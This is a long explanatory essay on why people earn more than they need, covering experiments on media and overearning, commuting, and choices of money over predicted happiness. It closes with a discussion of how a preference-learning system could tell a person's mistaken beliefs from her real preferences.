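In *Medium Maximization* (2003), the psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues studied what they call a medium. A medium is a token, such as points or money, that has no value in itself but that people receive for their effort and can exchange for something they want.

In one experiment, Hsee and colleagues offered students a choice between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task. A separate group faced the same choice, except that the work earned points, 60 for six minutes and 100 for seven. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 points for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task.

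The points had no other use and did not change the rewards, since six minutes of work still earned vanilla and seven still earned pistachio. Yet about twice as many students did the extra minute when points were involved. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage. A hundred points look much better than 60, and it is easy to overlook that the extra 40 can be exchanged only for a different flavour.

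They describe two other illusions. A medium such as money can make an uncertain result look certain. For example, a worker can count on a bonus of $5,000, but not on the calmer family life she hopes to buy with it. A medium can also hide diminishing returns, an effect they call an illusion of linearity. If a worker's salary goes from $60,000 to $120,000 and then to $180,000, the two raises look equal. But if each 20% increase adds one point of life satisfaction, the first raise adds 3.8 points and the second only 2.2.

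On a more charitable reading of the ice-cream experiment, some students may have concluded that the pistachio was better, because people often take a high price as a sign of quality. Those students would have been wrong about the ice cream but would still have understood what the points were for. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because most students already know whether they like pistachio.

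Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite a 2004 study by van Osselaer, Alba and Manchanda in which a medium also distorted people's choices. They cite other evidence that people respond to the face value of their wages even when buying power stays the same. A worker may therefore be pleased with a 5% raise in a year when prices rise by 5%.

Money is much more useful than the students' points, however. It buys almost anything and can be saved for years, so a person who picks the job with the bigger salary usually gets something extra. The ice-cream experiment shows that points can lead people to do more work even when the points bring no extra benefit, but it doesn't show how much of a salary's appeal comes from the number itself rather than from what the money buys.

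### More chocolate than they could eat

For *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and three colleagues tested whether people stop working once they have earned enough. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the procedure. Participants sat at a computer and listened to pleasant piano music. They could "work" by pressing a button that interrupted the music with a short, unpleasant noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers home.

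The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. The high earners listened to about 214 noises and the low earners to about 300, so the high earners did only about 30% less work even though they earned six times as much per noise. They could have earned everything they ate with about 86 noises, so 60% of their work went into chocolate they left behind.

To check whether the high earners would have enjoyed eating more than four chocolates, the researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many they would need to feel satisfied. The best number was four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*. This also suggests that the high earners' problem wasn't a wrong prediction of how much chocolate they would want. People who stopped to think about it gave about the right answer,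 and the high earners could probably have done the same if they had asked themselves.

### Good reasons to earn too much

Outside the laboratory, people who seem to earn too much may be saving for retirement, an emergency or their children. The ban on leftovers removed those reasons but left a smaller uncertainty about how hungry a person would be a few minutes later. Someone who expects to eat four chocolates but might want seven can sensibly earn a few spares, especially when earning each one means listening to only 20 short noises.

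In another experiment, earning too much made participants less happy. They earned jokes instead of chocolates, and the computer showed them all their jokes within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had too little time to read each one. The ideal number was 6.6 on average, which allows about 27 seconds per joke. Half the participants started work without any prompt and earned 11.3 jokes, which left about 16 seconds for each. The other half were first asked to think about how many jokes they wanted. They earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

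People may also have enjoyed pressing the button, or at least preferred it to sitting still. A third experiment tested this by telling some participants, once they had earned 12 chocolates, that they could earn no more. They could still listen to the noise, and would have carried on if they had liked the work for its own sake. Instead, they listened to fewer noises than people without a limit and reported being happier, even though the limit was three times what most people want to eat.

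Participants in this design may have been trying to please the researchers. A person given a button in a laboratory may assume that she is supposed to press it, and a message that she has reached the limit gives her permission to stop. If she is asked how many jokes she wants, she may infer that she should not earn too many. Real workplaces also have such expectations, but a worker who stays late to satisfy her boss still knows why she is working.

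Hsee and colleagues suspect that overearning is a habit left over from times when people had to gather as much as they could to survive. When food is scarce, having too little is far worse than having too much, and people who keep gathering without asking whether they have enough are less likely to go hungry. The experiments don't test this idea. If it is right, it explains why people overearn, but it doesn't make the uneaten chocolate any more useful. *The pursuit of happiness* similarly suggests that people's tendencies to get used to what they have and to compare themselves with others may be very hard to remove, because they help people adapt to their circumstances.

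### Greed and practice

*When enough is not enough*, by Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues, a Dutch team, again found overearning in two laboratory studies with real rewards. One study had 153 participants and the other had 185, of whom 133 came back for a second session. People overearned less in the second session, which suggests they learned from experience, but they still earned more than they needed.

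In both laboratory studies, greedier people overearned more. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that greedier people find the pursuit of wealth more important than others do, but don't mind the work any less. This makes it harder to call all overearning mindless. Someone who cares about accumulating wealth may press the button to serve that goal, even if it makes little sense to accumulate chocolate that she can't take home.

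Zeelenberg and colleagues also surveyed 472 people about whether they valued money or time more. Greedier people tended to value money more, and people who valued money more tended to report lower well-being. But this correlation doesn't show that valuing money over time makes people unhappy. A person with unpaid bills has good reason to value money more, and the bills themselves could lower her well-being. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change people's priorities, or at least follow people whose finances stayed the same while their priorities changed.

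### Richer, but still working

Whole countries have behaved much like the high earners. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would allow people to work far less within a century. Chicago Booth Review reports that output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only about 9%, from 1,963 hours to 1,790.

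These figures can't show that Americans work too much. Average pay did not necessarily rise as fast as output, and people in 2012 could buy things that nobody could buy in 1950, such as better medical treatment. Many workers also can't choose their hours. Someone who would happily give up a fifth of her pay to work a fifth fewer hours may have an employer who offers only full-time work. Hsee said of the laboratory work, "We're not claiming our result directly applies to real life", and he hoped that other researchers would test the idea in the field.

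### A journey that doesn't pay

Commuting comes closer to such a test, because people have some choice about where they live and work. Stutzer and Frey (2008), in *Stress That Doesn’t Pay*, studied 19,088 people in the German household panel between 1985 and 2003. Economists usually assume that people accept a longer journey only if they get something in return, such as higher pay or a cheaper home. If so, people with long commutes should be about as satisfied with their lives as people with short ones. Stutzer and Frey tested this with an equation that, in simplified form, looks like this:

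life satisfaction = α + β × commuting time + other factors

If pay and housing fully make up for the journey, β is zero. The other factors include age, education and family circumstances. Stutzer and Frey left out income and working hours because higher pay is supposed to be part of the compensation. Comparing only people with equal incomes would have made commuters look worse off even if their pay had made up for the journey.

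They found that β was negative. When they compared the same people in different years, a one-hour commute each way went with life satisfaction 0.20 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than no commute. For the average commute of 22 minutes, the loss was 0.10 points, or about one point on a scale from 0 to 100, which is as much as a 20% raise is thought to add. This is the loss that remains after counting any benefits in pay or housing that usually come with a longer commute. Stutzer and Frey calculate that the average commuter would need another €470 a month, about 35% of average earnings, to make up for it, though they don't insist on the exact figure.

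The table shows how much less satisfied people were with particular parts of life when they had a journey of an hour each way than when they had none. An asterisk marks differences too large to put down to chance.

| Satisfaction with | Difference on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Life as a whole | −0.20* |
| Spare time | −0.66* |
| Job | −0.24* |
| Health | −0.22* |
| Local surroundings | −0.08 |
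| Home | −0.03 |

Commuters were less satisfied with their jobs and no more satisfied with their homes, so they didn't seem to be getting better jobs or homes in exchange for the journey. Their families didn't seem to benefit either, since people were no more satisfied with life when their partner had a longer commute.

Some commuters may have underestimated the journey when they bought their house and now can't easily move. Stutzer and Frey therefore looked separately at 5,560 people who had changed their job, their home or both, and so had a chance to choose a better arrangement. Among them, an hour's journey was still associated with a loss of 0.12 points. That is about half the loss in the wider sample, so the difficulty of moving could explain part of the problem but probably not all of it. Even some of these people may have had little choice, for example if they had lost their previous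 job.

Even when researchers compare people with themselves, other things can change along with the commute. Someone who takes a worse job farther away may be less satisfied because of the job, which would also explain the lower job satisfaction in the table. The study is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison between different people, but weaker than the chocolate experiments, in which the researchers decided who would earn at which rate.

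Even if long journeys do make people less satisfied, commuters need not have forgotten what the money is for. Stutzer and Frey favour the explanation that people wrongly expect to get used to the journey, but get used to the higher income instead. They also consider weak willpower, since a person may keep putting off the search for a job closer to home. But that doesn't easily explain why people who had just changed jobs or homes were still worse off.

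A study by Simonsohn that they cite comes closer to showing a habit that no longer serves its purpose. People who moved from one American city to another tended to choose longer commutes if commutes were generally long in the city they left, even after accounting for the length of their own commutes there. They seem to have kept their old idea of a normal commute in a place where they could have had a shorter one.

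### Why facts may not help

Evidence that a raise adds little to people's lives gives a worker who expected more from it a reason to refuse longer hours. It may not sway a worker who keeps putting in long hours after paying off her debt, because she isn't basing her decision on what the money will do for her.

In the experiments, people earned about the right number of jokes after the researchers asked them how many they wanted. A limit of 12 chocolates also helped. Both methods worked without teaching people anything about the jokes or how much they would enjoy eating the chocolates.

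The philosopher Neil Levy (2012), in *Ecological Engineering*, defends changes of this kind on more general grounds. He argues that people are often bad at pursuing goals they endorse, and that changing their surroundings is likely to help more than trying to improve their minds with drugs or genetic engineering. He thinks this can respect their autonomy because it helps them achieve aims they already have. Levy relied partly on the claim that income has little effect on well-being once people can meet their basic needs. Later research contradicts that claim, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because people at any level of income can earn more than they have any use for.

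The worker could try this herself by writing down in January how much overtime pay she needs that year and what it is for, and asking her manager to stop offering her extra shifts once she has earned it. If the car then broke down, she could change her mind, but she would have to decide to work more rather than doing so by default, as she does now.

A reminder won't change everyone's behaviour. If asked what the money is for, some of the greedier people in the Dutch studies might say they want as much as they can get, and a person can want money for its own sake without making a mistake. A reminder helps only people who can name a purpose that they have already achieved or that the extra work doesn't serve.

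Nobody knows how many workers go on earning after money has stopped serving them. We can't work it out from Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião's experiment, because they asked everyone, including the people who saw no evidence, to estimate how a raise would affect their satisfaction before choosing a job. Answering that question may have reminded people what the money was for. To find out, researchers would need another group who chose between the jobs without answering it first.

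## When is choosing money over happiness not a mistake?

A worker might accept a longer work week to pay for a wedding, knowing that it will make her less happy. She hasn't overrated the money or forgotten what it is for. To find out how often people make such choices, researchers need to compare what people choose with what they expect to make them happiest. Comparing choices with later feelings wouldn't distinguish a deliberate sacrifice from a bad forecast.

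### Choosing the money anyway

Benjamin and colleagues asked 2,699 people in the United States paired questions of this kind. Some were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, some were students at Cornell University, and 1,000 were a representative sample of adults. In one scenario, the economists described a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and another that paid $140,000 but left time for only six. They asked people which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life.

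Across all the scenarios, 83% of people's choices matched their answers about which option would make them happier. But in each of the seven scenarios that offered more money, people chose the money more often than they expected it to make them happier. The figures for students exclude those who expected no difference in happiness, and some of the Denver patients were answering about satisfaction with life instead of happiness.

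| What people would give up for more money | Who answered | Chose the money | Thought it would make them happier |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour and a half of sleep a night | US adults | 25% | 19% |
| An hour and a half of sleep a night | Students | 69% | 47% |
| Living near friends | Denver patients | 48% | 36% |
| A short drive to work | Denver patients | 63% | 57% |
| Two free hours a week | Students | 58% | 49% |
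| A family gathering at Thanksgiving | Students | 27% | 20% |
| Fame after death as an artist | Students | 48% | 39% |
| Earning more than colleagues | Students | 55% | 43% |

The last row is a choice between money and status. Students could earn $105,000 where others at their level averaged $120,000, or $100,000 where the others averaged $85,000. Some chose the extra $5,000 even though they thought the higher rank would make them happier. The Denver patients faced the same choice, but the gap between their two answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

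Asking people both questions together may have encouraged them to look for a difference, so other groups answered only one. Across the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness was 7.4 percentage points in these groups and 10.8 among people who answered both. About a third of the larger gap may therefore come from asking the questions together, but the rest seems to be real.

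The gap also depends on what people predict. In Denver, choices differed from predicted happiness 17% of the time and from predicted life satisfaction 11%. Kahneman came to think that people care more about satisfaction than happiness. In a 2018 interview quoted in UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, he said that people want to be satisfied "with themselves and with their lives", and that this leads them in very different directions from pursuing happiness.

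### What people want besides happiness

To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options in each scenario on 11 other parts of life. They then estimated how much each comparison contributed to the choice. Leaving out the smaller terms, the result was:

choice = 0.46 × own happiness + 0.12 × sense of purpose + 0.08 × control over life + 0.08 × family's happiness + 0.06 × social status

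Each term on the right is how strongly a student thought one option was better in that respect, in steps on a seven-point scale. A one-step advantage in happiness therefore counted for about as much as a four-step advantage in purpose. Happiness explained more of the variation in choices than the other 11 predictors together.

Predicted happiness mattered less in big decisions. It explained 56% of the variation in students' choices between a free apple and a free orange, but only 24% when they chose between an interesting summer internship and a boring one that would help them get a job. Other aims explained another 13% of the variation in the internship choice. Of the students, 70% chose the boring internship, though only 38% thought it would make them happier. In a choice between more sleep and higher pay, purpose and the family's happiness both helped to explain who took the $140,000 job,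 but social status did not.

Afterwards, the economists asked the students about any cases where they had chosen the option they predicted would make them less happy. Only 7% called these choices a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret them.

Some people would apparently give up a lot of happiness for money. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which people chose between a life with high well-being and a low income and one with low well-being and a high income. Between 57% and 67% of British respondents chose the happier life, depending on how the researchers described well-being, so at least a third chose the richer one.

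### When the choice is real

People who choose between hypothetical jobs don't have to live with their choice. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin 2014), by the same four researchers, studied a choice with serious consequences. It surveyed 561 students at 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they wanted to spend their residency, the three to seven years of training in a specialty. A national matching system uses these rankings to assign students to programmes, and it is designed to give students good reason to rank honestly.

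For each of their top four programmes, students predicted how happy and how satisfied they would be there. They also rated its prestige, its location, the social life they expected and several other features from 1 to 100. The economists then estimated how each feature affected the odds of a student ranking one programme above another. For two programmes that differ only in prestige, the estimate works like this:

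log odds of ranking the more prestigious one higher = 2.5 × difference in prestige ÷ 100

With a difference of 20 points, the log odds are 0.5, which is a 62% chance of ranking the more prestigious hospital higher. But when the economists replaced the students' rankings with their predictions of happiness, the coefficient fell from 2.5 to zero. A student was no more likely to expect to be happier at the more prestigious hospital than at the other one. For predicted life satisfaction, the chance was about 53%.

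Students might have been accepting a few hard years for a happier career. To test this, the economists also asked them how happy they expected to be in their first ten years of work, in the rest of their career and after retirement. They combined these predictions using the weights that best matched the students' rankings. Even so, a 20-point advantage in prestige gave only about a 51% chance of greater predicted lifetime happiness. The students seem to have wanted prestige for reasons other than expected happiness, though some may have taken it as a sign of better training.

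The medical students also gave more weight to their partners' wishes than their own predicted happiness would justify. According to UCLA Anderson Review, students' rankings agreed with their predicted happiness or satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time, and Benjamin thinks most of the remaining choices were deliberate sacrifices. The study doesn't show whether students would make similar sacrifices for money, because a doctor's income depends mainly on specialty, which most of them had chosen long before they ranked the programs.

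*Unhappy Cities* (2016), by the economists Glaeser, Gottlieb and Ziv, found lasting differences in life satisfaction between American metropolitan areas, and people in declining cities were less satisfied than others. People still move to the unhappy cities, and newcomers are about as unhappy as long-time residents. If everyone wanted only happiness, people would keep leaving these places until lower rents and less crowding made those who stayed as happy as people elsewhere. The economists found that the less happy areas tend to offer higher real wages, and concluded that people give up some happiness for other things they want.

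But someone who overestimates how much the wages will improve her life would make the same move. The economists didn't ask people before they moved how happy they expected to be, so the moves in their data could reflect either mistakes or sacrifices. The residency study is better evidence of sacrifice because it compares students' choices with their own predictions.

### Where money and status rank

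For *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million choices about 126 aspects of life from 3,358 Americans who do small paid tasks online. People first rated how much they had of each aspect, from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes, such as four more points of their family's happiness or five more points of having their traditions honoured. Someone who picks family happiness here must value each point of it at least 1.25 times as much as a point of the other. The economists combined these choices to estimate how much people value one more point of each aspect. Their main estimates come from 896 people who answered questions about all 126 aspects.

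Parents' highest priority was their children's health, which was worth 67 times as much per point as the average aspect. Satisfaction with life was worth only about twice the average. When the economists sorted the aspects into 15 groups, finances came third, behind family well-being and a small group of broad goals such as "the happiness of you and your family". Status came next to last, above only national and global matters such as trust in the courts.

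The economists also used a computer program to group the aspects by meaning. On average, a point of financial security was worth about 2.6 times as much as a point of sleep. This could help explain why many people would accept a job that pays more but leaves less time for sleep.

These figures show what people want money for, but they don't show that more money will provide it. The economists deliberately asked about ends such as financial security instead of means such as income. A worker can be right to value security so highly and still be wrong to think that a 20% raise will give her much of it. Winners in the Swedish lottery study stayed more satisfied with their finances for years, which offers some support for her belief, but their prizes were much larger than a raise.

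Status may rank low partly because few people like to admit that they want to out-earn their neighbours. In a later survey, some of the same respondents rated how likely people are to downplay wanting each aspect because it would make them look bad. These ratings explained 15% of the variation in the estimates. Adjusting for them raised the estimated value of having a higher income than others, but left the overall order much the same.

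The medical students' choices are another reason to doubt that people care so little about status. When ranking programmes, they gave prestige about as much weight as how desirable their partner would find the programme. Medical students may be unusually ambitious, but people may also give status more weight in real decisions than they admit in a survey.

### What else money can do

Life satisfaction is a person's rating of her own life, so it can miss benefits to other people. A mother may work longer to pay for her son's dental treatment and end up less satisfied, while he gains more than she loses. Her rating reflects his gain only as far as it makes her feel better about her own life.

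Measures of life satisfaction can also miss some of the value of security. Suppose a family saves enough to get through six months without work. In a year when nobody loses a job, the money may seem to have done nothing, although it would have mattered greatly if someone had. People who feel safer may be more satisfied every year, but how safe they feel needn't match how much protection they have.

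Savings also give people independence. A worker with six months' pay in the bank can leave a boss who watches her all day. The women in Texas who worked under close supervision spent much more of their working time in a bad mood. She may value being able to leave even if she never does. The Cornell students' choices are consistent with this, since control over their lives mattered to them apart from happiness.

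Someone who earns money to give away doesn't need it to improve her own life. If satisfaction rises with log income, a worker on $200,000 who earns an extra $10,000 and gives it to someone on $20,000 does about eight times as much good as she would by keeping it. Most people probably don't want more money for this reason, though, since feeling generous ranked 107th of the 126 aspects.

These are good reasons to want money, but people can be wrong about them too. The boy's mother may believe he needs a private school when he would rather have her home for dinner. Evidence about her own satisfaction can't show whether she is right.

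### Mill on the love of money

John Stuart Mill gave a different defence, that people can reasonably want money for itself. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he argues that people desire only happiness as an end, and that those who want virtue for its own sake do so because it can become part of their happiness. He uses money to explain how this happens. Money is in itself no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people first want it for what it buys. But they come to associate it so closely with the pleasures it buys that they want the money itself, and owning it becomes "a principal ingredient of the individual's conception of happiness".

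In terms of de Font-Reaulx's formula, Mill thought that r, the worth of money in itself, could start at zero and grow. He had good reason not to dismiss a desire because of how it began, since few people would call it a mistake if a girl took up the piano to please her parents and came to love music.

However, Mill also observed that the desire for money often keeps growing while the desires it once served fade. This seems to describe the worker who still takes overtime after paying off her debt. Mill writes that such a person "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy" by having money, and whether his argument excuses her depends on which is true of her. If she enjoys watching her savings grow, she has found a new source of happiness. If she only expects to enjoy it, she may be overestimating how happy it will make her, like the worker who overrates a raise.

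Killingsworth's data give Mill some support, since happiness rises faster with income among people who say money matters to them. For someone one standard deviation above average in how much money matters to her, a 20% raise might add about 1.5 points instead of 1, still far below the 6.8 points people expect.

She may also keep working without enjoying the money or expecting to. Later in the same chapter, Mill separates desire from will. He says people can keep pursuing something out of habit after they have stopped wanting it for itself, and that the habit is no evidence that the thing is good. His argument is therefore a defense of someone who has come to love money and is happier for having it, but not of someone who works overtime only because she always has.

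He also approved of the love of money, power and fame only up to the point where it does more harm than good to the general happiness. Two colleagues competing for the same promotion may pass that point even if each would enjoy winning.

### Happiness as a signal

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker modelled why satisfaction fades. In their model, happiness evolved to steer people towards whatever helps them survive and reproduce, but it can rise and fall only so far, and people can't detect very small differences in it. If happiness measured success on a fixed scale, most of its range would be set aside for situations that a given person never faces. It guides people better if it compares their success with a benchmark that moves with their own past results and those of their peers. A person feels good when she beats the benchmark,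 but the feeling fades as the benchmark rises.

A worker whose pleasure in a raise has faded may still be getting everything the raise pays for. In the same way, when a cook weighs flour and resets the kitchen scale to zero before adding sugar, the flour is still in the bowl.

The model doesn't justify chasing the feeling itself. If she works in the hope of lasting contentment, she will be disappointed each time the benchmark moves. The model also gives her no reason to trust the feeling as a guide, because the feeling evolved to help her ancestors have descendants and may push her towards things she doesn't value. And the people in the model still choose whatever will make them happiest, even though happiness is only a tool of natural selection.

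Choosing money over happiness can be defended only if people also want things other than happiness. According to Benjamin and colleagues, Becker and Rayo argued in 2008 that even well-informed people will trade some happiness for other things they care about.

### Are the reasons real?

Christopher Hsee, who ran the ice-cream experiment, sees the gap between choice and predicted happiness as evidence of error. As Benjamin and colleagues describe his view, when choosing, people give too much weight to factors that seem rational, such as the size of a payoff, and too little to how they expect to feel. A student who takes the $105,000 job may be picking it only because the salary is larger. If so, people might mention a sense of purpose only afterwards, to justify a choice they made for another reason.

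The medical students rated the programmes after ranking them, so they too could have adjusted their ratings to justify their choices. Benjamin points out that this would have led them to predict more happiness at the programmes they had ranked highly, making the gap look smaller than it was. That answers the concern about predicted happiness, but a student who put a hospital first on a hunch might also have come to think of it as more prestigious, which would exaggerate how much prestige had mattered.

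Still, someone who wants to justify a choice would more naturally cite purpose or family than prestige, because those reasons sound better. The evidence that people sacrifice happiness for prestige is therefore harder to dismiss as people making excuses than the evidence that they sacrifice it for purpose.

People also don't always choose what they would want themselves to choose. In the 2012 study, Benjamin and colleagues asked many respondents both which option they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The answers differed 28% of the time. Weak willpower may explain some of those cases, but when the economists excluded those cases, aims other than happiness still helped to explain people's choices.

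A more serious limitation is that people may mispredict their happiness. When the worker who overrates the raise accepts the longer week, her choice matches her prediction, so she would count among the 83% even though she ends up worse off. Comparing choices with predicted happiness can show that people have other aims, but not that their choices are free of error.

A bad forecast can also make someone underestimate how much happiness she is giving up when she chooses money for a good reason. Suppose the longer hours will lower the worker's life satisfaction by eight points, and she accepts them to pay for the wedding. She expects the raise to add back 6.8 points, for a net loss of 1.2. If the raise adds back only one point, she will lose seven. She isn't wrong to want the wedding, but she agreed to the hours expecting to lose only 1.2 points, though she might be willing to give up seven,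 as the small shifts in choices in the 2026 experiment suggest many people would be.

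## Can a learner tell a mistaken belief from a real preference?

Ann and Ben both accept a 20% raise in return for longer hours. Ann expects the money to add six points to her life satisfaction and has no other use for it. Ben expects only one point, but he is saving for his wedding, which he wants whether or not it makes him more satisfied. The pull of the extra income on each of them is:

pull = w × b + m

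Here b is the gain in satisfaction the person expects, w is the weight they give to satisfaction, and m is how much they want the money for other reasons, measured in the same points. If w is 1 for both, the pull is 6 + 0 for Ann and 1 + 5 for Ben. Both will accept any hours whose burden is less than six points and refuse any whose burden is greater, so a value learner could observe their answers to a hundred such offers and find no difference.

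Now suppose they both learn that the raise will add one point. Ann's pull falls to 1, while Ben's stays at 6. If the longer hours take away three points, Ann now refuses the offer and Ben still accepts it.

A learner that mistakes Ann for Ben will help her choose working weeks that leave her two points worse off. The opposite mistake will lead it to talk Ben out of weeks that are worth three points to him.

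### Knowing everything a person would do

Watching Ann and Ben for longer would not, by itself, tell the learner what each of them wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even a learner that knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out from this alone what the person wants.

They describe a person as a pair, (p, R), where R is a reward function that represents what the person wants and p is a "planner" that turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including any false beliefs and bad habits. The learner sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. That behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because each one could be paired with a planner that produces exactly the same behaviour. For example, the planner could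 be one that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In the first, Ann wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. In the third, she wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

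A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her particular mistakes, such as how much she overrates a raise and whether she also overrates a holiday. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and pursues it in the opposite of the sensible way.

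People still manage to guess what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A machine also needs some assumptions of this kind.

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples resembles the case of Ann and Ben. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she is winning, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. Either goal would lead her to call, though they are exact opposites. In a footnote, they say that in practice we could tell which she wanted by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

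Telling Ann what a raise will do is like showing Alice the cards, but the theorem applies to this test too. If Ann refuses the longer hours after seeing the evidence, a learner could still conclude, however implausibly, that she values money except when she has just read research. The data alone can't rule this out, so the learner has to assume, reasonably, that learning a fact changes people's beliefs but not what they ultimately want.

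### Rational people can be hard to read too

Similarly, the economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) show in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that even a perfectly rational person's choices can't reveal which situations are best for her. Her well-being may depend on the options she had as well as the one she took, and she always chooses from some set of options.

Kőszegi and Rabin give the extreme example of a person who always chooses cake over a painful death. She might, in principle, be happiest if death were her only option, and no choice she made could prove otherwise. They are happy to reject this idea on the basis of common sense, but they argue that economists always add some assumption of this kind to the choices they observe.

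The missing assumption is less obvious when people choose to work long hours. A worker who accepts every offer of extra hours may be better off for having the offers. But Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people may dislike working hard and dislike turning work down even more, in which case she would be happiest if she never got the offers.

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, the same two economists consider people who become less happy after moving to a richer neighbourhood because they now rank lower among their neighbours. Some may have expected this and moved anyway, because they would hate to let envy decide where they live. Others may have wrongly expected to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours. A happiness survey could show that the move made both groups less happy, but not which people had made a mistake.

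Kőszegi and Rabin argue that for some purposes we don't need to tell mistaken beliefs from real preferences. They cite research in which people likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes, which suggests that the taxes helped them whatever their reasons for smoking. Researchers could similarly compare the life satisfaction of workers whose employers offer overtime with that of workers whose employers don't. That would be useful for drafting a law on working hours but less useful for advising Ben, because the value he puts on his wedding might not show up in his life satisfaction.

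### Using bets to find out what people believe

Kőszegi and Rabin are more hopeful about mistakes of fact. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they propose starting with choices where it is obvious what a person wants, such as more money rather than less. Those choices reveal her beliefs, which then help to interpret choices where her wants are less obvious.

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times, and a woman bets on tails even though a bet on heads would pay more on average. She seems to think tails is due, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. She also chooses between two gambles on the same flip. The first pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and the second pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She picks the second. If she knew the odds were even, this would make no sense, because the second gamble gives her the same chance of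 each fruit but less of it. But since she expects tails, she is choosing four oranges over five apples, so she must like oranges better.

One proposal is to use the same method on small investors who trade so often that fees take much of their returns. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may think they can beat the market. If they also bet that the shares they buy will do better than others, they probably trade because of a false belief. This remained a proposal because the existing trading data did not include such bets.

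A learner could offer Ann and Ben a bet on whether people who get a 20% raise gain more than three points of life satisfaction on average. One version of the bet reveals exact probabilities. A computer draws a number r between 0 and 1. A bet on "yes" then pays $1 with probability 1 − r if the answer is yes, and a bet on "no" pays $1 with probability r if the answer is no. For someone who thinks "yes" has probability P, the two bets are equally good when:

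(1 − r) × P = r × (1 − P)

This is true only when r equals P, so the value of r at which a person switches from "yes" to "no" is the probability she gives to "yes". Ann might switch at 0.9 and Ben at 0.1.

The bet would have to be about other people, because Ann could win a bet on her own satisfaction by misreporting it. But people expect more from a raise for themselves than for others, so the bet would understate her error. Köszegi and Rabin also point out that people may use a bet as insurance. Someone with savings in the stock market might bet on a crash because that is when she would most need the money.

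The cause of a mistake can be unclear even when the mistake is obvious. A pregnant woman might plan to give birth without anaesthetic and then ask for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her interests if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier plan is the better guide if she gave in to temptation. The same uncertainty arises with a worker who plans to leave at five but says yes whenever her boss offers overtime.

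### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Instead of arranging bets, a learner can treat a person's beliefs as one more unknown and infer them along with the goals:

P(goals, beliefs | choices) ∝ P(choices | goals, beliefs) × P(goals, beliefs)

The last term is the probability the learner assigned to each combination before it saw any choices. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a similar formula but simplifies it by assuming that the person being observed has perfect knowledge of her surroundings. This assumption does no harm if she can see everything that matters. A learner that made the same assumption about Ann would set b to 1 and have to raise m to 5, which would give her the same values as Ben.

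Without the shortcut, Ann's and Ben's choices still don't help the learner tell a mistaken belief from a real preference, because both explanations predict them equally well. If the learner starts out thinking that people like Ann are three times as common as people like Ben, it will still think so after a hundred job offers.

A learner can infer more from other kinds of behaviour. Evans and colleagues simulated a person walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. Their program inferred which places the walker liked, which ones the walker thought were open, and how strongly nearby treats tempted them. In one case, the walker took a long route to a vegetarian café. The route avoided a doughnut shop, but it also led towards a noodle shop that was closed. The program inferred that the walker liked noodles if they thought the noodle shop was open; otherwise, the route was no evidence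 either way.

In another case, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

This method requires someone to list the possible errors in advance. Evans and colleagues also used human judgment as the standard for a good inference. That is sensible for choices about lunch but risky for choices about money, because nearly everyone in the 2026 survey overrated raises, and a panel of such people would see nothing wrong with Ann's expectations.

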